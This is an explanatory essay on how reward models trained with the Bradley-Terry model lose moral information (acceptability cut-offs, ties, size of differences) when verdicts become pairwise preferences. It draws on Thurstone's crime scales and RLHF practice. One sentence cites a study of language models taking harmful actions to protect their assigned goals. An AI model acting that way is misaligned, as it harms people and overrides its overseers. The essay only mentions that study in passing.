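# What reward models lose when moral verdicts become pairwise preferences

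## What does a reward model learn from a pair, and what is a moral verdict?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers use that number to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Most reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The record of that choice, called a pairwise preference, shows which answer won but not how good either is on its own. Moral judgments, however, are often about a single act. People call a lie wrong or a favor optional without comparing it to another act, and such a judgment is called a moral verdict. To train a language model on moral judgment through comparisons, developers have to convert verdicts into pairs. How much information this loses depends on the statistical model that turns pairs into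 numbers and on what a verdict is, which philosophers dispute.

### From choices to scores

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

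Comparisons became the usual training data for reward models partly because people find them easy to make. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a rater who doesn't know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can still pick the safer or more accurate of two. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points, which left no middle option and made each comparison a forced choice. According to Lambert, training then reduced the eight grades to a binary label. Other datasets begin with ratings, where judges score each answer on a fixed scale, and their makers pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. In each case, the "chosen" answer is only better than the one it was paired with, and both may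 be good or both bad.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes applying this process to moral judgments about self-driving cars. Annotators see two simulated drives and mark the one with the more ethically appropriate conduct. A drive's score is the sum of the scores of its actions, and training fits these sums to the annotators' choices. The label records which drive was better but not whether either was acceptable.

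In a more everyday case, a user asks a chatbot for a reference letter for a friend who is not qualified for the job. The chatbot might write an honest letter that praises only what the friend does well, politely refuse, exaggerate the friend's real experience, or invent credentials, such as a degree the friend never earned. The first two answers are acceptable and the last two are not.

### The Bradley-Terry model

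The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo first set it out in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

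The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the answer with the higher score. A gap of 2 gives 88%. With scores made up for illustration, the four letters might look like this:

| Answer | Moral verdict | Score | Predicted share preferring it to the exaggerated letter |
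|---|---|---|---|
| Honest letter | Acceptable | 2 | 88% |
| Polite refusal | Acceptable | 1 | 73% |
| Exaggerated letter | Unacceptable | 0 | – |
| Letter with invented credentials | Unacceptable | −2 | 12% |

The honest letter is as far above the refusal as the refusal is above the exaggerated letter, even though only the exaggerated letter is unacceptable.

Training works backwards, from the choices to the scores. For each pair it computes a loss, the penalty that training tries to shrink:

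$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the honest letter scores 1 higher than the refusal. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the honest letter and 1.31 if the judge chose the refusal. Each pair also pushes the gap wider or narrower, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the answer the judge rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 73 of 100 judges choose the honest letter, their 73 pushes of 0.27 balance the other 27 pushes of 0.73, and the gap settles at 1. If all 100 choose it, nothing pushes the gap narrower, so it keeps growing for as long as training lasts. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much morally better that answer is.

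A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. Each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score directly, so the network has to infer the score from features of the text. The score of a new reference letter therefore depends on the features it shares with answers in the training data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this scarcity of comparisons with a public contest between chatbots, where 130 language models met in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 each on average. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow.

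### How developers use the score

In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal result, which Zhao derives, training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Real training only approximates this result. Suppose the starting model wrote exaggerated letters ten times as often as honest ones. The honest letter scores 2 points higher, so with β = 1 training multiplies its relative odds by e², about 7.4, and exaggerated letters remain slightly more common. With β = 0.5 the factor is e⁴, about 55, and honest letters become more than five times as common.

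Developers can also use the score without retraining the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Rejection sampling selects the highest-scoring answers in the same way, commonly from 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and then trains the language model on them. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and therefore relies on the same assumptions.

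### What the formula assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists several of these assumptions and says they often fail in practice. The most basic is that one number sums up each answer. The honest letter is more useful to the friend, while the refusal is less likely to mislead the employer by omission. The score has to combine both considerations.

The chance of a choice then depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, so the scale has no zero point from which to judge whether a score is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that developers who want to use the score as a safety gate need an extra calibration step. The differences must also add up, which Hamilton and colleagues state as a rule about odds. If judges favor the honest letter over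 the refusal by about 2.7 to 1, and the refusal over the exaggerated letter by the same odds, they must favor the honest letter over the exaggerated one by the product of those odds, about 7.4 to 1, which is the 88% in the table. No set of scores can therefore reproduce majority choices in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The basic model also doesn't allow ties, so a judge who finds two answers equally good must still pick a winner. Statisticians have long had versions that allow ties, but the standard reward-model loss has no term for them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites one such version by Rao and Kupper from 1967 and another by Davidson from 1970.

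Another assumption is Luce's choice axiom, from which the Bradley-Terry model can be derived. Under the axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Fang and colleagues mention the best-known counterexample, the red bus and the blue bus. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color, one would expect the two buses to split the bus riders and the car to keep its half. But the axiom keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1, so the car's share has to fall to a third. For the letters, the axiom implies that having just seen the invented credentials does not make a judge more lenient toward the exaggeration. Training also treats comparisons as independent, although Lambert points out that preferences can shift while a person labels many examples in a row.

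Finally, all judges share one scale. Sun and colleagues describe a set of assumptions about annotators that would make the formula true. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each answer and then picks the answer with the higher total, with no randomness. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. On this account, the honest letter has a true score of 2 and the refusal has a true score of 1, and the 27% who choose the refusal are the people whose bias favors it by more than 1 point. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same formula follows from other assumptions, including one that places the randomness in the comparison rather than in the annotators.

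This account fits moral disagreement awkwardly. Some annotators may believe, on reflection, that loyalty to a friend outweighs candor toward a stranger. The model treats their choices as random deviations from a true score, each drawn independently from the same distribution, but a person with a settled conviction will lean the same way on every prompt about friends. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, acknowledges that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematics dataset are. The problem is more serious when the judges come from different moral traditions. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgment in the allocation of humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward fitted to many cultures would average them and could return a rule that none of them holds. Mixture models relax the assumption of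 a shared true score by giving each group of judges its own scores, but Fang and colleagues describe them as notoriously difficult to analyze.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model used to pick good answers only has to rank answers correctly, which would make several of these assumptions less important. Whether a correct ranking is enough for moral verdicts depends on what else a verdict contains.

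### Three views of a moral verdict

On one view, acts are better or worse by degrees, and a verdict depends on whether an act reaches a cut-off on that scale. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce, have traditionally put the cut-off at the top, so that anything short of the best available act is wrong. A more lenient version puts it lower and lets it vary with the situation. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross, 2006) gives the example of a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village. He may be permitted to stay at home if going would risk his life, but he must send a box of tablets if that would save the villagers. To fit this view, a reward model would need the cut-off for each prompt as well as its scores. For the reference letters, the cut-off lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

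Norcross himself would drop the cut-off. If morality required people to give 10 percent of their income to charity, going from 9 to 10 percent would matter far more than going from 11 to 12, although each step moves about the same amount of money to people who need it. He concludes that utilitarianism should only rank acts and measure how much better one is than another. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that right and wrong can be derived without a problem from a property that comes in degrees, and that Norcross cannot show every threshold to be arbitrary. *Degrees and Demands*, another reply, argues that morality does make demands, but sometimes in degrees.

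If Norcross is right that there is no moral cut-off, pairwise training doesn't lose one. But it still doesn't produce the ranking he wants, which includes how much better one act is than another. Nearly everyone would agree that giving 12 percent is better than giving 11, and that it is better than giving nothing. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to either comparison alone produces a very large gap between the two scores, even though one difference is twelve times the other. The scores reflect the size of a moral difference only where people disagree more often about small differences than about large ones. That may be true of close calls between letters, but it isn't true where a small difference is obvious.

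On the second view, a verdict is a category that a rule assigns to an act. Deontologists, who hold that duties bind people regardless of the total good at stake, usually think this way. As Norcross says, whether an act is a lie or a kept promise is not naturally a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, in which everything a person might do is exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible. For example, returning a friend's car by the agreed time is obligatory, while buying the friend dinner as well is optional and goes beyond the call of duty. The scheme works only if obligations never conflict.

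Under a rule against deceiving employers, the exaggerated letter and the one with invented credentials are violations, while the honest letter and the refusal are not. A reward model that fits this view would act as a classifier. Its score would have to drop sharply when a single false sentence is added to an otherwise identical letter, and better prose could not make up for the drop. The rule gives no reason to prefer the honest letter to the refusal, but a forced choice between them still produces a winner, perhaps for its helpfulness or tone. Training then puts that difference on the same scale as the difference between honesty and fraud.

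The third view holds that moral comparison yields a partial ordering, a ranking with gaps in it. In some pairs of acts one is better than the other, but other pairs are incommensurable. On the broader definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, this means that neither is better and they are not equally good. The entry gives the everyday example of choosing between studying law and studying philosophy. The honest letter and the refusal could be another example, if usefulness to a friend and caution toward an employer have no common measure. Both would still be better than either dishonest letter. On this view, to judge an act acceptable might just be to judge that no available alternative is better.

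A single score cannot represent such a gap, because either two scores are equal or one is higher. A reward model could instead score each answer separately on each value at stake, and rank one answer above another only when it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. It would also need data from judges who were free to decline the comparison, because a 50% split in forced choices looks the same whether the judges found the two letters equally good or could not rank them.

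## Can wrongness be measured by asking which of two acts is worse?

Long before anyone trained a reward model, Louis Thurstone asked students which of two crimes was worse and used their answers to place the crimes on a numerical scale. He described the results in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). Like the Bradley-Terry model, his method places two items further apart the more people agree on how to rank them. This works well for crimes that people find hard to rank, but badly for the clearest moral judgments, on which nearly everyone agrees.

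### Thurstone's crime scale

Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offenses, among them homicide, rape, forgery, libel, smuggling and vagrancy. He paired each offense with every other, making 171 pairs, and told the students to underline the more serious one in each pair. If two offenses seemed "equally serious, or equally inoffensive", they still had to underline one, even if it was a guess. No more than five students left any one pair blank. Thurstone said that he was measuring seriousness as the students judged it, and that by an objective standard they might be quite wrong.

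The answers gave him a percentage for each pair. For instance, 75.4% of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging. To turn percentages into distances, he borrowed a model from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities. A person who compares two nearly equal weights by hand sometimes picks the wrong one, and makes fewer mistakes as the difference grows. Thurstone supposed that judgments of crimes waver in a similar way. Each crime has an average seriousness *s*, but it seems somewhat more or less serious from one judgment to the next, and this variation follows a normal curve. The chance that a judge calls crime A worse than crime B is then

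$$P(A \text{ worse than } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sigma_{AB}}\right).$$

Here σ_AB is the standard deviation of the perceived difference, and Φ is the function that turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with the logistic function in place of Φ.

Thurstone used the formula in reverse to turn percentages into distances. In his example, 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, while only 55% call B worse than C. The formula gives a distance of 1.28 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C. To get one score for each crime, he assumed the same spread for every pair, used it as his unit, and combined each crime's distances from all the others.

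Statisticians call the result an interval scale. Unlike an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, it also allows comparisons between differences, as the Celsius scale does for temperatures, but its zero is a convention. Thurstone put his zero at vagrancy, the offense that the students found least serious, so that no score would be negative. The scale alone therefore doesn't show whether the students thought vagrancy was wrong at all.

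He then checked the scale by using it to predict the percentages. Seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562. After estimating a separate spread for each crime, Thurstone calculated that 83% of the students should call seduction worse, and 82% had done so. Many other predictions were closer, though some missed by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9. Some of this accuracy came from the separate spreads. When placing the crimes, Thurstone had assumed one spread for all pairs, as the basic Bradley-Terry model also does. Under that assumption, the scores for seduction and forgery would give a prediction of about 76%.

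Rape came out at the top of the scale and homicide second, even though 56% of the students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Rape ranked first because it stood higher in the comparisons with the other 17 offenses. Thurstone thought that unreliable data might be to blame for the reversal. With 266 students, a 56% majority is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance could only just explain it.

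He also admitted that the formula describes one person judging the same pair repeatedly, whereas his data came from 266 people who each judged it once. A distance on his scale therefore mixes how much each person's judgments vary with how much people disagree with one another.

### Later crime scales

Clyde Coombs repeated the experiment with American students in the 1960s and published the results in 1967. Trynes (1993) reports in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* that Coombs's ranking was much like Thurstone's, but rape had dropped to second place and the other sex offenses had fallen relative to violent and property crimes. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original 171 pairs to 260 college students and found a correlation of 0.51 between their scale and the one from 1927. Stone called the similarity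 remarkable, but a correlation of 0.51 means that the old scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. Vagrancy is at zero on all three scales, and it would stay there even if students stopped thinking of it as an offense, as long as it remained at the bottom of the list.

*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) tested the link between agreement and magnitude more directly. Eighty students judged all pairs of 10 crimes in two ways, by a forced choice of the more serious crime and by a graded answer about how strongly one outweighed the other. The graded answers correlated very highly with the percentages from the forced choices. For these crimes, agreement among the students was a good guide to the strength they reported, which is the best evidence in favor of Thurstone's method. But Borg also found that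 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups, who divided the crimes into sets that they could not compare in seriousness. He concluded that the scale describes a regularity of the population, and that no single student need have had such a scale in mind.

Some researchers have treated the distances as amounts of harm. Kwan, Ip and Kwan (2000), in *Crime Index With Thurstone's Scaling of Crime Severity*, used paired comparisons of 15 types of crime to construct a weighted crime index for Hong Kong. Such an index multiplies the number of crimes of each type by a weight, so the weights need a true zero. Suppose theft scores 1 and robbery scores 3 on an interval scale. If a city goes from 100 thefts and 10 robberies to 60 thefts and 25 robberies, its index rises from 130 to 135. Adding 1 to both scores would fit the paired comparisons equally well, but the index would then fall from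 240 to 220.

Thurstone later looked for a true zero for the value of presents, though not for crimes. In a 1952 lecture, *The Measurement of Value*, he described an experiment then in progress in which people chose between one birthday present and two others together. If the value of two presents together is the sum of their separate values, only one zero will make the numbers add up. Suppose two presents score 1 and 2 on an arbitrary scale, and the pair scores 5. Adding 2 to every score gives 3, 4 and 7, which do add up. To do the same for crimes, one would have to ask people about combinations of offenses as well as single ones, and assume that the wrongness of two offenses together is the sum of their separate wrongness.

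### What a distance measures

An experimenter can use a balance to check whether pairs of weights that people confuse equally often differ by equal amounts. Thurstone noted that there is no independent measure of the seriousness of crimes. Researchers must therefore assume that equal disagreement about two pairs of crimes means equal differences in seriousness, and a New Zealand study shows how much depends on this assumption.

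Trynes asked 78 students and soldiers to compare 10 crimes, from possessing cannabis to murder, in all 45 possible pairs. Six of 40 women and 1 of 37 men called rape worse than murder. From these counts, she found a gap between the two crimes of 1.04 on the women's scale and 1.93 on the men's. The men's gap depends on one man's answer, so it doesn't show that men saw almost twice as large a moral difference between the crimes as women did.

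The total length of a scale is similarly ambiguous. The students' scale ran from 0 to 6.36 and the soldiers' from 0 to 5.72. Trynes followed Coombs in using length to measure agreement, and took the longer scale as a sign that the students agreed more with one another. She also concluded from the positions of the crimes that the students saw them as relatively more serious. Either could be true, but forced choices can't distinguish between them, because a group that agrees more will always have a longer scale.

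### When everyone agrees

The ambiguity matters most where agreement is nearly complete. Both formulas then turn small changes in the percentage into large changes in distance:

| Share who call A worse than B | Distance in Thurstone's model | Gap in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 |
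| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

The Bradley-Terry gaps are the logarithms of the odds. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, so the gap is ln 19, or about 2.94. At 100% both the odds and the gap are infinite.

Clear moral categories produce this kind of pair. If people share a rule that forbids some acts and permits others, they will all say any forbidden act is worse than any permitted one. They will disagree only when comparing two forbidden acts or two permitted ones. The formula then gives modest distances within each category and an unlimited distance between the categories, however mild the forbidden act.

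In the New Zealand study, 16 of the 45 pairs were unanimous. Everyone agreed, for example, that murder is worse than theft. Thurstone's own procedure can't handle the infinite distances that unanimous pairs imply, so Trynes used one that Edwards had proposed in 1957. It treats those pairs as missing data, so the judgments people were surest of contributed nothing to the scale. It estimates the gap between two neighboring crimes from how each compares with the same third crimes.

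Murder's score depended entirely on the seven people (9%) who thought rape was worse, because everyone had called murder worse than each of the remaining crimes. If four of those seven had chosen murder, its distance from rape would have grown from 1.34 to 1.76. If all seven had, murder would have had no score. This happened in two subgroups. Trynes couldn't place murder on the male soldiers' scale, and she couldn't place arson or anything more serious on the female students' scale.

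Earlier studies seem to have avoided the problem partly because some people made mistakes. Trynes calculated from Coombs's data that about 2% of Coombs's students must have called murder less serious than receiving stolen goods. Borg regarded such answers as errors of judgment. If he was right, the distance between the two crimes on Coombs's scale measures how often students underlined the wrong one. If students with the same moral views had been more careful, the crimes would have been further apart on the scale.

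As the charity example showed, agreement doesn't measure the size of a moral difference. Nearly everyone would agree that stealing a coworker's pencil is worse than leaving it alone, and that murder is worse than stealing a pencil. Suppose 99% agree in each case. If doing nothing wrong scores 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives stealing the pencil 4.6 and murder 9.2, which makes stealing a pencil exactly half as bad as murder. The model also predicts that 99.99% of people will call murder worse than doing nothing wrong, and no survey of ordinary size could show that prediction to be mistaken.

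Adding more acts to the list can help, but only if there are enough borderline comparisons to connect its ends. Between the pencil and murder lie shoplifting, burglary, assault and many other wrongs. If people disagree somewhat about each neighboring pair, the small distances between neighbors add up to a long one. This is how Trynes could put murder 5.38 above possessing cannabis even though everyone agreed about that pair. But where a rule draws a sharp line, everyone agrees about every pair that crosses it, so no chain of comparisons can measure the step from permitted to forbidden. Even where a chain exists, the total distance depends on how much people disagree about each pair in it.

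### Instability near certainty

Near-unanimous pairs can also distort the scores of acts that people never compared with each other. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) studied this mathematically in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model, a small error in one near-certain probability can change a prediction about a different pair.

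Suppose a reward model is trained on data that compare arson and kidnapping only with shoplifting. 99% of judges call arson worse than shoplifting, and 98% say the same of kidnapping. Those are odds of 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the model should predict odds of about 2 to 1, or 67%, that a judge will call arson worse than kidnapping. That prediction depends entirely on the difference between 1% and 2% of judges dissenting on an easy comparison.

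Training never reproduces the percentages exactly. Using the same percentages, Xu and Kankanhalli considered two models that had learned the 99% slightly wrong, as 98.01% and 99.99%. The first would predict an even split between arson and kidnapping. They say the second would predict 96%, although their formula gives 99.5%. With either figure, errors of about one percentage point make the difference between a toss-up and near certainty. They prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1. They also prove that it affects a broad class of models that use only differences between scores, including Thurstone's when all pairs have the same spread.

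Their argument concerns pairs for which the model has no direct evidence. If the training data included enough comparisons of arson with kidnapping, they would settle how the two compare. But most answers to a prompt are never compared with each other in the data, and when raters unanimously prefer one answer in a pair, the gap between the two scores depends partly on when the developers stop training.

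### Asking how strong a preference is

One response is to collect evidence of how strong a preference is, as well as which act it favors. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the strength of a preference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. To choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre, an AI system needs to know how much worse the catastrophe is.

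The ResponseRank method sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, using some sign of strength such as how quickly a person chose. It sorts only within groups where the sign should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's choices, because some people choose faster than others. Training then favors scores whose gaps follow that order. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In simulations, where the true distances were known, ResponseRank recovered them better than the Bradley-Terry model.

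Kaufmann and colleagues also tried three signs of preference strength on real data, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and each pair was judged four times. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures how well such models pick the better answer. Agreement among the four judges worked best, raising performance by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. The judges' own ratings of a preference as "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times did poorly.

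For moral judgments, this result is mixed. Agreement helps pick the better answer, but it also places stealing a pencil halfway to murder on a scale of wrongness. Judges' own statements of how strong their preferences are could in principle distinguish trivial wrongs from grave ones. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these statements helped so little because they are noisy and because the method could use only comparisons with different strength labels. Borg's students, who gave graded answers about a short list of familiar crimes, may have had an easier task than crowdworkers judging thousands of different texts. A benchmark that checks which answer scores higher also tests only indirectly whether the distances between scores are right.

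Another approach builds the stated strength into the loss as a margin *m*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

The margin is larger when the judge says one answer is much better. If the chosen answer currently scores 1 point higher, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training pushes the scores apart much harder. This helps separate grave wrongs from minor ones early in training. But a margin sets no upper limit on the gap. If every judge agrees that stealing a pencil is slightly worse than leaving it alone, the two scores still keep moving apart. To prevent this, the loss would also have to penalize gaps that are too wide for the strength of preference the judges reported.

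### Language models as the judges

Researchers now ask language models Thurstone's question to find out what the models value. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), language models judged which of two violations of moral principles was worse, across seven principles. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents a Bradley-Terry scale of how severe a model finds various harms. The paper sets the scores to sum to zero and notes that the scale has "no absolute zero". Leaving out any one wording of the question or reversing the order of the options barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. That is good evidence for the order of the harms, but the distances between their scores could still be arbitrary.

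*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) used the choices of ten recent language models to rank 229 acts. Each question described two people by one act each, such as returning a lost wallet or punching a friend in an argument, and the model had to choose which person was morally better. As with Thurstone's "equally inoffensive" crimes, the model could not call the two people equally good, even though the researchers' scale for labeling the acts had a level for behavior with no clear moral weight, such as drinking orange juice in the gym.

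The researchers turned about 1,713 choices per model into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Elo is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, and a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Every act starts at 1000. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the result is unexpected. The average therefore stays at 1000 whatever the acts are, so in a list containing only crimes, the mildest would end up well above 1000.

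Elo ratings avoid infinite scores because each act takes part in only about 15 comparisons. An act that won all 15 against opponents with equal ratings would gain 16 points each time and finish at 1240, however admirable it was. Zhang and colleagues noticed this effect among the 20 acts they used for further tests. In 24 of the 200 combinations of a model and an act, the act had won or lost every comparison, and they warn that its rating may understate how extreme it is. Twenty of the 24 involved acts they had labeled extreme virtues or extreme wrongs.

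A perfectly consistent judge presents a more general problem. To calibrate their method, Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge who always picks the option with the higher value. They point out that this judge's choices establish only the order of the options. The Elo procedure still produces definite distances between them, but these depend on the schedule of comparisons and the number of points at stake in each. The real models were not perfectly consistent, so their ratings contain some information about close calls. The distances lack this information for pairs on which a model would never change its answer.

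The study mainly tested whether language models add up a person's good and bad acts. The ten models compared people described by two acts each, and the sum of the two single-act ratings explained 73% of the variation in the results. But even when the sums were almost equal, people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong scored 35 points higher than people with two minor virtues, a lead that corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. When 25 human participants judged five such contrasts, they agreed with the models 62% of the time, which was not reliably different from an even split.

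Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models give extra weight to extreme acts when they judge a whole person. The advantage rose to 43 points when the researchers left out acts that had won or lost every comparison, so those acts did not produce it. But the models may simply add up the acts, while the ratings understate how far an extreme act lies from an ordinary one. The researchers allowed for a curved relationship between the summed ratings and the results, but this adjusts the sums, not the distances between single acts. Telling the two explanations apart would require a measure of how good or bad each act is that doesn't come from counting wins.

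## What information disappears when verdicts are rewritten as pairs?

Counting how often each act is preferred leaves uncertain how much better one act is than another, and it doesn't show where acts stop being acceptable. A judge who prefers an honest reference letter to an exaggerated one may accept both, accept only the honest one, or reject both, but the recorded preference is the same in all three cases.

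### The missing zero point

The reason is that the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If someone adds a constant *c* to both, the predicted chance of preferring A becomes

$$\sigma\big((r_A + c) - (r_B + c)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Adding a constant *c* to every reward score leaves the model's predicted preferences unchanged. The training loss depends only on these predictions, so it stays the same too. If the cut-off between verdicts was at 0.5 on the old scale, it is at 0.5 + *c* on the new one, and no number of pairs is enough to determine *c*.

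The four reference letters had scores of 2 (honest), 1 (refusal), 0 (exaggerated) and −2 (invented credentials). A strict judge who accepts only the honest letter might set the cut-off at 1.5, while a lenient judge who accepts everything except invented credentials might set it at −1. If both judges see the same differences between the letters, they make the same choices in every pair, so a reward model trained on the strict judge's choices will be no stricter than one trained on the lenient judge's.

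The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, because people compare answers to the same prompt. A developer who found the cut-off for reference letters could not reuse it for tax advice, where a fraudulent answer might score 5 and a sound one 8. A single network scores all prompts, so its scores for similar prompts probably don't vary independently. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that scores can be meaningfully compared only when similar training comparisons connect the answers. If a dataset compares letters only with letters and tax advice only with tax advice, nothing in it fixes one group of scores relative to the other. Zhao therefore advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, and would judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to.

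Psychologists have long faced the same limit, which is why Thurstone had to choose a zero for his crime scale. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, calls it the one problem that all comparative methods share. A person may judge one item more positively than another without finding either attractive. The limit also affects comparisons between people, since someone who likes everything on a list and someone who dislikes everything on it can rank it identically. Finding the zero requires more information, such as whether the person would rather reject both options.

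### Counting the loss

A small example shows how much information a comparison can lose. Suppose two acts each have an even chance of being acceptable, independently of each other. The four combinations of verdicts are equally likely, so the two verdicts together give 2 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Now suppose a judge who cares only about acceptability compares the two acts and may call a tie. The first act wins a quarter of the time, the second wins a quarter of the time, and they tie in the remaining half. The information in the result is

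$$\tfrac14 \log_2 4 + \tfrac14 \log_2 4 + \tfrac12 \log_2 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The missing half bit comes from the ties, which leave open whether both acts are acceptable or both unacceptable.

If the judge has to pick a winner and flips a coin when the acts tie, the record holds one bit. But that bit is random half the time, so on average it gives half a bit of information about the verdicts.

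| What the judge records | Information about the verdicts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on each act | 2 bits | Nothing |
| A comparison that allows ties | 1.5 bits | Whether tied acts are both acceptable or both unacceptable |
| A forced choice, with a coin flip for ties | 0.5 bits | Also whether the acts tied |

After a forced choice, the chosen act has a 75% chance of being acceptable and the other act a 25% chance, so a developer who read "chosen" as "acceptable" would be wrong a quarter of the time.

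Larger sets lose much less information, provided that judges may call ties and recognize only two categories. If a set contains at least one acceptable and one unacceptable act, the acceptable act wins the comparison between them, and every other act ties with one of the two. The comparisons therefore determine every verdict unless all the acts tie. If the verdicts on *n* acts are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of that is 2/2ⁿ, or one in eight for four acts and about one in 500 for ten. One bit is then missing, namely whether the acts are all acceptable or all unacceptable, so the average loss for ten acts is only about 0.002 bits out of 10.

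This result depends on the acts being independent, and answers to the same prompt usually aren't. A chatbot asked for a soup recipe will rarely write anything unacceptable, while answers to a request for help with fraud may all be bad. Suppose two answers share a verdict 90% of the time, and both are bad as often as both are good. Together, their verdicts carry 1.47 bits of information. A comparison that allows ties keeps 0.57 bits, and a forced choice keeps only 0.10.

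The result also requires judges to see no differences within a category. A judge who prefers the honest letter to the refusal, and the exaggerated letter to the one with invented credentials, will rank all four letters without ties. The cut-off could then lie above them all, below them all, or in any of the three gaps between them. If those five positions are equally likely, the ranking leaves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about the cut-off's position unknown, and this figure grows with the number of letters.

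### How judges break ties

People who must choose between two equally acceptable answers usually find some other difference to go by. If they chose at random instead, developers could detect ties by asking many people about the same pair and looking for an even split. Random choices would also do little harm, because they would pull the two answers' scores together.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset and the instructions given to its annotators. Each annotator rated two answers separately and then compared them on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. The scale had no option for equally good answers, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look more closely. Annotators were told to prefer the shorter answer if the two were tied in every other respect.

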